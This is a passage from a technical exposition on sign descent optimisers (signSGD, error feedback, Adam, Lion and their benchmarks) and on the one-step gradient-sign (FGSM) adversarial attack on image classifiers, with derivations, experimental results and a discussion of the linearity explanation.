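These are lower bounds, and the actual drops on the two quadratics can be larger, but the ranking of the two steps is the same. In the first case, the gradient step lowers the loss by 0.035 and the sign step by 0.078. In the second, the gradient step lowers it by 0.5. The sign step lowers it by 0.219, which is more than its bound because the step doesn't change the three weights whose derivative is zero.

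Balles and colleagues turn this into a general finding. Sign descent does well when two things hold: the Hessian is concentrated on its diagonal to some degree, and its largest eigenvalue far exceeds the average one. The ratio of the two guarantees is

$$\frac{\|g\|_1^2 / L_\infty}{\|g\|_2^2 / L_2} = \phi(g) \, \frac{d L_2}{L_\infty}, \qquad \phi(g) = \frac{\|g\|_1^2}{d \, \|g\|_2^2}.$$

The density $\phi(g)$ is 1 when all gradient entries have the same size and $1/d$ when only one is nonzero. The diagonal condition is the dependence on axes again. A Hessian with eigenvalues 100 and 1 has $L_\infty = 101$ if its eigenvectors lie along the axes. Turned by 45 degrees, it becomes

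$$\begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5 \\ 49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

for which $L_\infty = 200$, while $L_2$ stays at 100. In synthetic quadratic problems, Balles and colleagues ran both methods for 100 steps and found the expected pattern. Gradient descent won easily on evenly curved or rotated problems, and sign descent won on problems with one dominant eigenvalue and some alignment with the axes.

There is some evidence that real networks meet both conditions. Several studies of trained networks found that the Hessian had a few very large eigenvalues and many near zero. There is less evidence about the diagonal. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, cite measurements from 1988 in which the diagonal held between 10% and 60% of the total absolute value of the Hessian's entries. For a randomly oriented Hessian, they calculate an average share of about $1.57/d$, which is tiny for any real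 network. But the networks of 1988 were small. It is also uncertain how dense the gradient is, because its density can fall to $1/d$ even on a quadratic. Bernstein and colleagues measured the density throughout the training of a small image classifier and found dense gradients, though the noise was dense too.

### Oscillation at a fixed step size

Suppose the loss is $w^2/2$, the weight starts at $w = 0.05$, and $\eta = 0.1$. The derivative is positive, so the sign step moves the weight to $-0.05$. The derivative is negative there, so the next step moves it back to $0.05$. The weight alternates between these two points forever, and the loss never changes. Gradient descent with the same $\eta$ multiplies the weight by 0.9 at each step and converges.

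Adding up the bound for a fixed sign step over $T$ steps shows how general the problem is. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, then

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|g_t\|_1 \le \frac{\Delta}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta L_\infty}{2}.$$

More steps reduce the first term but not the second. In the example, $L_\infty = 1$ and the second term is 0.05, the size at which the derivative gets stuck. Restoring the factor $\|g\|_1$ removes this floor when the gradient is exact, and so does a decreasing step size. Leplat and colleagues propose shortening a weight's step only when its derivative changes sign twice in a row, using a fraction of the full step chosen to keep the derivative near zero.

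If the number of steps is known in advance, the best fixed $\eta$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta / (L_\infty T)}$. Nobody knows $\Delta$ or $L_\infty$ before training, so practitioners try several step sizes and keep the best. Medyakov, Stanko and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-SGD via Parameter-Free Optimization*, estimate both quantities during the run. After each step, their method, ALIAS, divides the change in the gradient, in the $\ell_1$ norm, by the largest change in any weight. This ratio is a local estimate of $L_\infty$. ALIAS adds up all such estimates so far and sets

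$$\eta_t = \sqrt{\frac{\text{estimated gap}}{\text{sum of the local estimates}}}.$$

After $t$ steps the sum is at most $t L_\infty$, so it also supplies the factor of $T$ in the ideal formula. The simplest choice for the gap is the initial loss minus a known lower bound, which is zero for cross-entropy. With batches, the method has to compute two gradients per step on the same batch, because comparing gradients from different batches would mix curvature with noise.

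Medyakov and colleagues prove convergence only for convex losses. In experiments, they trained language models of 130 and 350 million parameters and fine-tuned an image model. Their methods performed as well as tuned signSGD and a tuned version of Adam, or slightly worse. Skipping the search for a step size made the whole process about 1.5 times as fast.

### Noise that reverses the average step

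The second failure needs no curvature at all. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, consider the loss $w/4$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$. The true derivative is $1/4$ everywhere, so the weight should move left. Suppose the gradient estimate is 4 with probability $1/4$ and $-1$ with probability $3/4$. Its average is correct:

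$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times (-1) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

But its average sign is $\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{4} = -\frac{1}{2}$. SGD lowers the loss by $\eta/16$ per step on average, while signSGD raises it by $\eta/8$. The rare large gradients outweigh the frequent small ones in the average, but signSGD gives every gradient the same weight. A smaller step size slows this increase but doesn't reverse it.

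A larger batch helps because it averages the gradients before taking the sign. With three examples per batch, the average gradient in this example has the right sign 58% of the time, and with 100 examples about 85%. Bernstein and colleagues give a general bound. If entry $i$ of the true gradient is $g_i$ and its estimate has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, then

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \le \frac{\sigma_i}{|g_i|}.$$

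The sign is wrong only if the error is at least as large as $|g_i|$, and the error's average size is at most $\sigma_i$. Using a batch of $n$ examples divides $\sigma_i$ by $\sqrt{n}$, so wrong signs remain common only where the true derivative is small and matters little.

Their convergence theorem assumes that each batch has as many examples as the run has steps, so a run of 1,000 steps would need a million gradient evaluations. Small batches are enough if the noise in each gradient entry is symmetric and has a single peak, but the noise in the example doesn't meet this condition.

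The order of averaging and taking signs matters. In a distributed version of signSGD, each machine sends only its signs and a server takes a majority vote. With the noise above and one example per machine, the majority vote of three machines gives the right sign only 16% of the time, compared with 25% for a single machine, and adding more machines lowers the rate further. Each machine therefore needs a larger batch. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) also recommends larger batches, for the related reason that averaging over more examples brings the noise closer to Gaussian.

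Momentum also averages gradients before taking the sign, but it does so over successive steps. If the gradients are independent and $\beta = 0.9$, the running average has 1/19 of the variance of a single gradient, the same as the average of a batch of 19. However, some of the gradients in the running average are out of date. Momentum also doesn't remove the problem entirely, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that their counterexamples extend to sign descent with momentum.

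One of those counterexamples shows that sign steps computed from random gradients can make no progress toward the minimum. The loss is $\langle a_1, w \rangle^2 + \langle a_2, w \rangle^2$, with $a_1 = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $a_2 = (-0.5, 1.5)$, and each step uses one of the two terms at random. At $w = (1, 1)$ the two possible gradients are $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 3)$. Their signs are $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so the two weights always move by equal amounts in opposite directions and their sum stays at 2. On that line the loss is never below 2, its starting value, although its minimum is zero at the origin. The full gradient is $(2, 2)$, and a sign step computed from it would lower both weights equally, moving them straight toward the minimum.

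Karimireddy and colleagues' own remedy is error feedback, which stores what the sign leaves out and adds it to the next step. Let $r$ be the stored remainder, initially zero. Each step computes

$$p = \eta g + r, \qquad s = \frac{\|p\|_1}{d} \, \mathrm{sign}(p), \qquad w \leftarrow w - s, \qquad r \leftarrow p - s.$$

If $p = (0.3, -0.1)$, the method applies $s = (0.2, -0.2)$ and carries the difference $r = (0.1, 0.1)$ into the next step. As a result, $w - r$ changes by exactly $-\eta g$ at every step, so it follows the SGD update, with gradients computed at the nearby point $w$. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the method eventually converges at the same rate as SGD. On image classifiers it matched SGD's accuracy while sending about 1/64 of the data. The correction also affects which of several perfect fits the method reaches. Because it makes sign descent behave like SGD, it is useful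 for saving communication but less useful if the sign step is the better direction.

### Adam as damped sign descent

Adam takes a different approach to noise and shortens the step where the sign is unreliable. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1 - \beta_1) g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1 - \beta_2) g^2.$$

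At step $t$ it updates the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + c}, \qquad \hat m = \frac{m}{1 - \beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{1 - \beta_2^t}.$$

All operations apply entry by entry. The constant $c$, often $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero, and the two corrections compensate for starting the averages at zero. The common variant AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

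With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = c = 0$, Adam uses only the current gradient, and the update becomes $g / \sqrt{g^2} = \mathrm{sign}(g)$. Adam's first step is also a sign step, apart from the effect of $c$, because the bias corrections give $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$.

For later steps, Balles and Hennig leave out $c$, write $m$ and $v$ for the corrected averages, and rearrange the update:

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (v - m^2)/m^2}} \; \mathrm{sign}(m).$$

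The average square minus the squared average is a variance, so $v - m^2$ estimates the noise in each gradient entry. The sign of the momentum sets the direction, and the damping factor in front of it depends only on how large the noise is relative to the average gradient. This factor is close to 1 for a nearly noiseless entry, 0.71 when the standard deviation of the noise equals the average gradient, and 0.32 when the standard deviation is three times as large. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) shows that $v - m^2$ is exactly a variance only when $\beta_1 = \beta_2$.

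In the example with gradients of 4 and $-1$, long averages would settle near $m = 0.25$ and $v = 4.75$, so Adam would take about 11% of a full sign step, in the right direction. This protection is limited, because the known examples in which Adam fails to converge use similar noise.

Balles and Hennig also explain why this form of damping makes sense. Suppose an estimated sign is right with probability $\rho$, and we multiply it by $\gamma$. The expected squared distance to the true sign is $\gamma^2 - 2\gamma(2\rho - 1) + 1$, which is smallest at $\gamma = 2\rho - 1$. This factor is 1 when the sign is certain and 0 when it is no better than a coin toss. Under Gaussian noise, the best factors for the two noise levels above are 0.68 and 0.26, close to Adam's 0.71 and 0.32. The match is not exact in practice because the calculation concerns the sign of a single gradient, while Adam uses the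 sign of the momentum.

Although the damping factors have a sensible purpose, training may not depend on them. Balles and colleagues tested this by training small convolutional networks on two image collections, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one variant of Adam, they shuffled the damping factors at random among the weights, and in another they gave every weight the average factor. Both variants trained almost exactly like ordinary Adam with the same step size. In these networks, Adam's performance depended mostly on the sign, and it hardly mattered which weight got which factor.

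The experiment left part of the damping in place. Balles and colleagues shuffled and averaged the damping factors separately within each weight matrix, filter or bias vector, so each kept its own typical factor, which could still change over time. The networks were also small image classifiers, trained for 6 and 10 passes over the data. Adam's advantage over SGD is much larger in language models.

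### Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, found a sign method by automated search. They represented optimisers as short programs, started from AdamW, and let an evolutionary algorithm change, add and delete lines. The best program divided a momentum term by the square root of its own square. It had kept Adam's division but lost the separate average of squared gradients, and what remained was a sign. After simplification they called it Lion:

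$$u = \beta_1 m + (1 - \beta_1) g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta \, (\mathrm{sign}(u) + \lambda w), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1 - \beta_2) g.$$

The term $\lambda w$ is weight decay. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, $u$ is the updated momentum, and Lion is Signum with weight decay. The default values are 0.9 and 0.99, so the latest gradient counts for 10% in the current step but only 1% in the stored average.

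Lion stores one number per weight where Adam stores two. It doesn't damp its steps, so they are longer for the same $\eta$ and it needs a smaller learning rate. Chen and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to 2% on ImageNet photographs and results similar to or better than Adam's on language. The advantage grew with the batch size and shrank below 64 examples per batch, as expected of a method without damping.

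### How much of Adam's performance the sign explains

One explanation for Adam's lead in language models was that text produces gradient noise with occasional extreme values, which Adam tolerates better than SGD. *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (Kunstner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training transformers with gradients computed on the whole data set, which removes the noise. Adam's lead over SGD did not shrink, and on some tasks it grew. Sign descent was sometimes worse than SGD with small batches, but with the full batch and momentum it closed most of the gap to Adam. Adam's advantage therefore does not require noise, and its similarity to sign descent is the obvious candidate for the cause.

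Word frequencies may explain why sign descent works well on text. Most distinct words in a text are rare, and the weights tied to a rare word have small average gradients, so gradient descent moves them slowly. A sign step moves them as far as any other weight. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses a simple language model, which predicts each word from the one before it, under a realistic distribution of word frequencies. In this setting, the number of steps that sign descent needs grows only with the square root of the dimension. General-purpose bounds for related methods predict much faster growth, so they leave out much of what makes sign descent effective on text.

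The most thorough measurements come from Orvieto and Gower, who trained more than 1,300 language models. For their main comparison, they trained models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), tuning each method separately. Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz (2026), in *ZEMA*, repeated this setup with other optimisers. The table gives the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on held-out text, so lower is better.

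| Method | Orvieto and Gower | Dadsetan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ZEMA | – | 22.18 |
| AdamW | 21.86 | 22.79 |
| Signum (sign of the momentum) | 23.23 | 25.25 |
| RMSprop (Adam without momentum) | 27.04 | 26.71 |
| Lion | – | 29.10 |
| signSGD without momentum | 36.78 | – |
| SGD with clipped gradients | 37.76 | – |
| SGD | 53.62 | – |

Orvieto and Gower calculate that Signum closes 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam. This slightly overstates how well Signum does, because plain SGD is a weak baseline. Signum closes 91% of the gap between Adam and SGD with clipped gradients, which is closer to what practitioners would use. The remaining gap still matters, since Adam reached Signum's final perplexity with three quarters of the training budget. Sign descent also needs momentum to do well, as signSGD without it hardly beat clipped SGD.

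The remaining gap seems to come from the damping. Orvieto and Gower found that replacing the noise estimate in Adam's denominator with a constant gave little or no improvement over Signum. In a small quadratic model of a transformer's loss, they found that the noise estimate varied over time and between groups of weights, which a constant can't reproduce. This is consistent with the shuffling experiment, because each group of weights kept its own typical damping there. Shuffling the factors within each matrix of a language model would show whether the typical damping is enough in that case too.

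ZEMA is more direct evidence for the damping. It measures how strongly the examples in the current batch agree on the sign of each gradient entry, converts that into a factor between $-1$ and $1$, and averages the factors over time. It has no running average of squared gradients. Dadsetan and colleagues gave it AdamW's learning rate without further tuning, and it still finished 0.61 points ahead of AdamW. AdamW led for roughly the first third of the run, so a shorter run would have favored it. When they fine-tuned larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, the two methods were within 0.05 points of each other. A sign scaled by confidence can evidently match Adam, at least at these sizes. For weight matrices, *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) describes Shampoo as Muon with an added adaptation to noise, just as Adam is Signum with one. In its experiments, Shampoo needed fewer training tokens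 than Muon.

The size of the gap also depends on batch size. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared 11 optimisers on models of up to 720 million parameters. Signum and Lion did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but improved greatly with batches eight times as large, where both beat AdamW in the shortest runs. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, found that rankings of optimisers can reverse between batch sizes even after full retuning. In their analysis of signSGD with momentum on a noisy quadratic, the best step size rises with the square root of the batch size in directions where noise dominates, and almost in proportion to the batch size where curvature dominates. A single step size for all weights can't scale both ways. The 96% figure was measured at one batch size, and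 the sign probably explains more of Adam's performance in large-batch training than in small-batch training.

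## The one-step gradient-sign attack

FGSM finds the perturbation that raises the loss most when no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, using the linear approximation in place of the true loss. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(w, x, y) + \langle \nabla_x L(w, x, y), \, \delta \rangle.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\delta$, so this is the sign-descent problem with pixels in place of weights and the direction reversed. The perturbed input is

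$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)).$$

The attack needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker also clips the result to that range, which can only make the perturbation smaller.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solve the same problem for the other $\ell_p$ norms. Writing $g$ for the input gradient and $q$ for the dual exponent, they get

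$$\delta_i = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i) \left( \frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q} \right)^{1/(p-1)}.$$

As $p$ grows, the exponent $1/(p-1)$ goes to zero, so in the limit the step depends only on the signs of the gradient entries. The cases $p = 2$ and $p \to 1$ again give the Euclidean and $\ell_1$ steps, here applied to pixels.

### Untargeted and targeted versions

The formula above is untargeted, since the attacker only wants the model to stop giving the correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label $t$ and lowers the loss for that label instead:

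$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x, t)).$$

With the cross-entropy loss, this step gives the largest first-order increase in the probability of $t$. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes this variant. If there are only two labels, the two formulas give the same perturbation, because lowering the probability of one label raises that of the other. With more labels they usually differ, and a targeted step can fail by raising the probability of $t$ without making it the highest.

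Goodfellow and colleagues tried a targeted gradient step on random noise instead of photographs. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small colour pictures. One step made the network predict the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. The step always worked for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes. They warned that the rate might fall with more classes, since the step may also raise the score of some other class.

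Attacks that aim for a chosen label seem to need less extra perturbation on larger images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared targeted and untargeted attacks under the $\ell_2$ norm on the same pictures at several resolutions. Targeted attacks needed only slightly larger perturbations, and the gap narrowed as the resolution rose.

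### How much the loss rises

Putting the FGSM perturbation back into the linear approximation gives a predicted rise of

$$\epsilon \, \|\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\|_1.$$

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states that, for any norm, the predicted rise in the loss is the budget $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the input gradient. For example, under the max norm, if the entries of a 784-pixel gradient have an average size of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the predicted rise is 0.784.

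If the loss is smooth in the input, with constant $K$ under the max norm, the argument that bounded the loss after a sign step on the weights also bounds the error here:

$$\Big| L(w, x + \delta, y) - L(w, x, y) - \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x L\|_1 \Big| \le \frac{K}{2} \, \epsilon^2.$$

Halving the budget halves the predicted rise and quarters the bound on the error. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) uses an expansion with the same order of error. However, many networks are not smooth in this sense because their units are ReLUs, which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. The gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and no finite $K$ covers those jumps.

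FGSM can find the worst perturbation even when the linear approximation is far off about how much the loss rises. Take logistic regression, a linear classifier for two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Let $s = y(w^\top x + b)$, which is positive when the classifier is right, so that the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$. The loss always falls as $s$ rises, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers $s$ most. This is exactly the FGSM perturbation, $\delta = -\epsilon y \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, which lowers $s$ by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$. If $s = 2$ and the attack lowers it by 7.84, the loss rises by 5.72. The linear approximation predicts a rise of only 0.93, because it uses the slope at $s = 2$ and the loss gets steeper as $s$ falls.

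### The dimension argument

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score to explain why such small changes can do so much. If $w^\top x$ has $n$ inputs and the weights have an average size of $m$, the perturbation $\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$ shifts the score by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^n |w_i| = \epsilon m n.$$

The max norm of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$ however many pixels there are, but the shift grows with $n$.

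Random signs do much worse. If each pixel moves by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ on the toss of a coin, the average shift is zero, because the contributions mostly cancel. Its standard deviation is

$$\epsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \epsilon m \sqrt{n},$$

with equality when all the weights have the same size. For an MNIST picture with $n = 784$, $m = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by 7.84 and a random one typically by about 0.28. Both change every pixel by 0.1, and both have a Euclidean length of 2.8, so the whole difference comes from the direction. Luck is no substitute for the gradient here. By a standard bound on sums of random signs, the chance that a random pattern achieves even half the aligned shift is below 1 in $10^{42}$.

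A person might see about the same amount of speckle in both perturbed pictures. This is why testing a model on random noise shows little about how it will respond to an attack.

### The original experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of model. The softmax classifier in the table computes one linear score per label and turns the scores into probabilities. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs near certain stored points. Confidence is the average probability that the model gave to its wrong answers.

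| Data | Model | Budget $\epsilon$ | Error under FGSM | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| MNIST | Shallow softmax | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | Twelve maxout networks, averaged | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| MNIST | Shallow RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

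The logistic regression misclassified only 1.6% of clean digits. The RBF network also made many mistakes under attack, but its confidence in them was very low, compared with its 60.6% confidence on clean digits. Averaging twelve networks gave little protection against an attack on the whole group.

The budgets are on different scales. Unlike the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 pictures were preprocessed, which left their values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a budget of 0.1 there is a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the brightness range. The paper's best-known example is an attack on GoogLeNet, a large classifier of its time, using a picture of a panda. The budget was 0.007, which matched the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

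These results are for undefended models from 2014, and the MNIST budget is large. They show that one step, which takes little compute, was enough to defeat such models. However, an error rate under FGSM is only a lower bound on the error rate under the best attack with the same budget.

### Does a larger image make the attack easier?

The dimension argument gives the shift in the score, but the attack succeeds only if the shift is larger than the score it has to overturn. For a linear classifier, that requires

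$$\epsilon > \frac{s}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Tanay and Griffin object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) that the clean score also grows with $n$. If the pixels and weights keep the same distributions, the ratio of shift to score stays constant, so extra pixels don't help the attacker.

They tested this with two linear support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s. One used the usual 28 by 28 pixel images and the other used versions enlarged to 200 by 200. The perturbation needed a Euclidean length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones to make the classifiers mislabel 99% of the test digits. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the attack was no easier with fifty times as many pixels.

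They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each picture has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives about equal weight to each of the 5,000 pixels on the right. If those weights are 1, the FGSM shift is large, at $5{,}000\epsilon$, but the score has to move by 2,500 to reach the boundary. The attacker therefore needs $\epsilon = 0.5$, which turns the right half grey, so a person couldn't name the class either. A linear model with many inputs can be robust, so linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

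Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make a different correction, based on the weights networks have before training. These are usually random, with variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps the scores at a stable size. The typical weight $m$ then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the shift $\epsilon m n$ grows like $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ rather than $\epsilon n$. With $m = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the shift is 2.8 for 784 inputs and 38.8 for the 150,528 inputs of a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient grows like $\sqrt{n}$ in a wide class of untrained ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture.

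They then checked trained networks by enlarging CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256, copying pixels to fill the space, and training convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and the networks became easier to attack, although their accuracy on clean pictures did not change.

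This seems to contradict the result for support vector machines, since both experiments enlarged pictures without adding real detail. The difference may come from how each model divides its weight among the copies of a pixel. Suppose one pixel with weight $m$ becomes $k$ identical copies. A support vector machine prefers weights with a small Euclidean length, so it gives each copy $m/k$, which leaves the score and the $\ell_1$ norm unchanged. If the copies instead get independent random weights of size $m/\sqrt{k}$, the weights partly cancel on a clean picture and the score stays about the same size. But an attacker can choose the sign of the change to each copy separately, which increases the attack's effect on the score by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$.

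Training doesn't necessarily remove this vulnerability. In a linear model, gradient descent gives the weights on all copies of a pixel the same update, so their initial differences never disappear. Convolutional networks share weights between positions, so this explanation applies to them only roughly. But it fits another observation by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who found that gradients were larger on test pictures than on training pictures and that the discrepancy grew with $\sqrt{n}$. They suggest that networks may revert to their initial behaviour away from the training data.

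Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes and found that, across several architectures, the distortion needed for a given success rate fell as the number of pixels rose. The extra detail in the larger photographs did not help the classifiers enough to prevent this. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. The results for copied pixels are a reason to suspect the networks, at least in part.

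### How far linearity explains the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose units such as ReLUs because nearly linear functions are easy to train, so an attack that works on a linear model should also work on the network. Besides the success of FGSM, they offered two pieces of evidence. First, when they increased $\epsilon$ along the FGSM direction for one MNIST digit, the scores for all ten labels followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the network kept choosing wrong labels over a wide range of $\epsilon$. Second, when a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example built for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, which is far from linear, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases.

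Simon-Gabriel and colleagues support a modest version of the claim. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and strengths of regularisation, and attacked them with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of the input gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever method was used. For changes that small, the linear term accounts for most of the damage. However, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the most common budget for CIFAR-10 as 8/255, about six times as large.

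Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are linear between a picture and its FGSM version. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and their algorithm finds every boundary between regions along a straight line. The line from a picture to its FGSM version crossed many regions, whereas both would lie in the same region if the linear explanation held strictly. In one comparison, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction. The gradients along the FGSM line also differed from the gradient at the original picture by more than 250% on average.

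They conclude that the linear explanation is false. That is right for the strict version, but the attack needs much less than a constant gradient. The total change in the loss is

$$\int_0^1 \langle \nabla_x L(w, x + \tau\delta, y), \, \delta \rangle \, d\tau,$$

so it is enough that the gradient keeps a positive inner product with $\delta$ over most of the path. An average error of 250% combines changes in the gradient's length with changes in its direction, and only the latter can make the inner product negative.

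This weaker condition can be proved for fully connected networks with random weights. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) shows that such a network is approximately linear along its own gradient, without needing it to be linear in every nearby direction. A single gradient step then reverses the sign of the output with a probability that approaches 1 as the dimension grows, even though the step becomes negligible next to the input. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proved an earlier result of this kind, with a step about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as long as the input.

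Some theorems show that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point lies close to a decision boundary. Montanari and Wu point out that this would explain why adversarial examples are common, but not why one gradient is enough to find them. Their theorem addresses the second question, but only for ordinary gradient steps on untrained networks, so it makes the success of FGSM on trained networks more plausible without proving it.

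Making a network less linear doesn't seem to help it resist attacks, which is the harder problem for the original hypothesis. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) cites evidence that less linear classifiers are no more robust. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions over the same distance, so they were more linear. Salvatore and colleagues add that linearity doesn't easily explain why repeated steps beat a single one. Their explanation is geometric. The set of inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, so nearly every picture lies close to every class. They also note that researchers don't agree on the cause.

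The evidence best fits the view that approximate linearity along the gradient explains why a single step is so effective, while vulnerability itself depends on how large the gradient is compared with the score that the attack has to overturn. A linear function can be steep or flat. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear a network is, but a flat linear network would show hardly any drop, so the measure partly reflects the size of the gradient.

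### The attack and the optimiser compared

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle*, state that FGSM follows the signSGD update, applied to the input. They also extend signSGD to black-box attacks, in which the attacker estimates the gradient from differences in loss between nearby inputs and takes its sign. These estimates are very noisy, and taking the sign keeps a few extreme entries from dominating the step.

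The update rule is the same, but almost everything around it differs.

| | signSGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Variable changed | Weights $w$ | Input $x$ |
| Direction | Lowers the loss | Raises the loss for the correct label, or lowers it for a target label |
| Source of the gradient | Average over a batch | Usually one input |
| Limit on the change | $\eta$ per step, usually none on the total | Hard limit of $\epsilon$ per pixel in total |
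| Number of steps | Many | One |
| What matters | The final weights, but the path affects which solution training reaches | Only the perturbed input |

The attacker usually wants to use the whole perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Any change within that limit counts as acceptable, so a smaller one has no advantage, and to first order every pixel with a nonzero derivative $g_i$ adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ to the loss. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) accordingly describes FGSM as using the same attack strength on every input feature. An optimiser has no budget to use up, and it needs shorter steps to settle near a minimum.

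Convexity adds to the asymmetry by helping the attacker and hindering the optimiser. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so it never falls below its linear approximation. Where the scores are close to linear in the input, the loss therefore rises at least as much as predicted in an attack step, as in the logistic regression example, and falls at most as much as predicted in a descent step.

A full step is not always best. An attacker who wants the least visible change looks for the smallest $\epsilon$ that causes a wrong answer. If the network is strongly nonlinear, a full step may overshoot a region of wrong answers, which is one reason to take several smaller steps.

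The max norm is also easier to justify for pixels than for weights. The image format gives all pixels the same unit of brightness, so a limit of 0.03 means the same thing for each. Other inputs may not share a unit. If a loan model takes age in years and income in thousands of dollars, a single $\epsilon$ makes no sense until someone rescales them.

Weights may have no natural common unit. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's bias and incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output of the network unchanged. But a sign step of 0.01 in the rescaled network is equivalent to changing the original incoming weights by 0.001 and the original outgoing weights by 0.1, so sign descent trains the two networks differently. FGSM produces the same adversarial example for both, because they compute the same function and therefore have the same input gradient.

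## Iterated gradient-sign attacks

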